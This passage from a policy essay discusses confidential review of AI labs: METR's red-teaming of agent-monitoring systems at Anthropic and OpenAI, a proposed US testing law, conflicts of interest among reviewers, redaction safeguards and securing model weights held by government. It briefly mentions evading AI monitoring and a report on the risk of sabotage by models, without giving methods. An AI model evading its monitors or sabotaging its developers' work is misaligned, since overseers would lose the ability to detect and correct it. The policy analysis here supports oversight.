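### Inspectors and disclosure to government

Reviewers who work inside a laboratory can also test its systems. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A mandate to publish training details would not have revealed these weaknesses, and publishing the weaknesses before they were fixed would have helped anyone trying to evade the monitoring.

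All of this depended on the companies' consent, as did the teams OpenAI admitted in November, but a government can make access compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and provide whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data, weights and details of the architecture and training. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban on release is the stronger threat, because a year of fines at the minimum rate would be less than 1% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year.

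In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that supports H.R. 8094, also proposed disclosure to government. Congress could already subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should see METR's full assessment. A subpoena could produce documents quickly, but Congress would still need experts to interpret them, since METR's team found much of the evidence ambiguous.

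Disclosure to government has the same basic weakness as METR's assessment, because the public still has to trust someone who has seen the evidence. But it has a large advantage over publication in limiting existential risk, because officials could learn that a company was close to automating its research without every other company learning how to do it.

### Making confidential review trustworthy

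A company that chooses its reviewer can choose a friendly one, or punish a critical one by refusing access next time. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses; it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

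A company could still choose a reviewer less careful than METR. A regulator could appoint the reviewer from an approved list, pay for the work through a levy on developers, and bar reviewers from joining the company for a year or two. It could also set the questions in advance. Anthropic could not then have dropped the check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which would have shown how much computing it was using to make its faster progress safe.

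Companies may also redact information because it is embarrassing or commercially useful to hide, so one safeguard is to let the reviewer judge the redactions. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions "justified on balance". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text noted. The November assessment is therefore unusual, and readers know this only because METR had the right to tell them. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the November redactions without endorsing it.

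A law could go further and let an independent arbiter overrule redactions, or make them expire after a year or two, when rivals would have less use for the information. Companies could also publish sensitive measurements as an index. If Anthropic set the first value of a measure to 100 and published only the changes, outsiders could see whether progress was accelerating without learning the true level. Rivals would still learn that Anthropic had found something that worked, but the index wouldn't show them what it was.

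Thieves might target the reviewer or the government. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A government agency that held several companies' weights would be a much more valuable target. The EU limits what its AI Office may request and requires strong security for what it receives. US officials could go further by leaving the weights on the company's servers, running their tests there and taking away only the results. METR's assessment did not need the weights, so a government that wanted to track acceleration would not need to collect them either.

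Officials might also keep a danger to themselves. An agency could want a model's hacking ability for its own spies, or hesitate to embarrass a company the government relies on. Congress could require the agency to show its full findings to bipartisan committees, and protect employees who report concealed dangers to them. It could also require the agency to publish a short conclusion by a fixed date and state whether that conclusion depended on secret evidence. If officials had received the private version of Anthropic's August report and had 30 days to publish such a conclusion, the public could have learned by mid-September that the acceleration might already exceed two, instead of learning it from METR in November.
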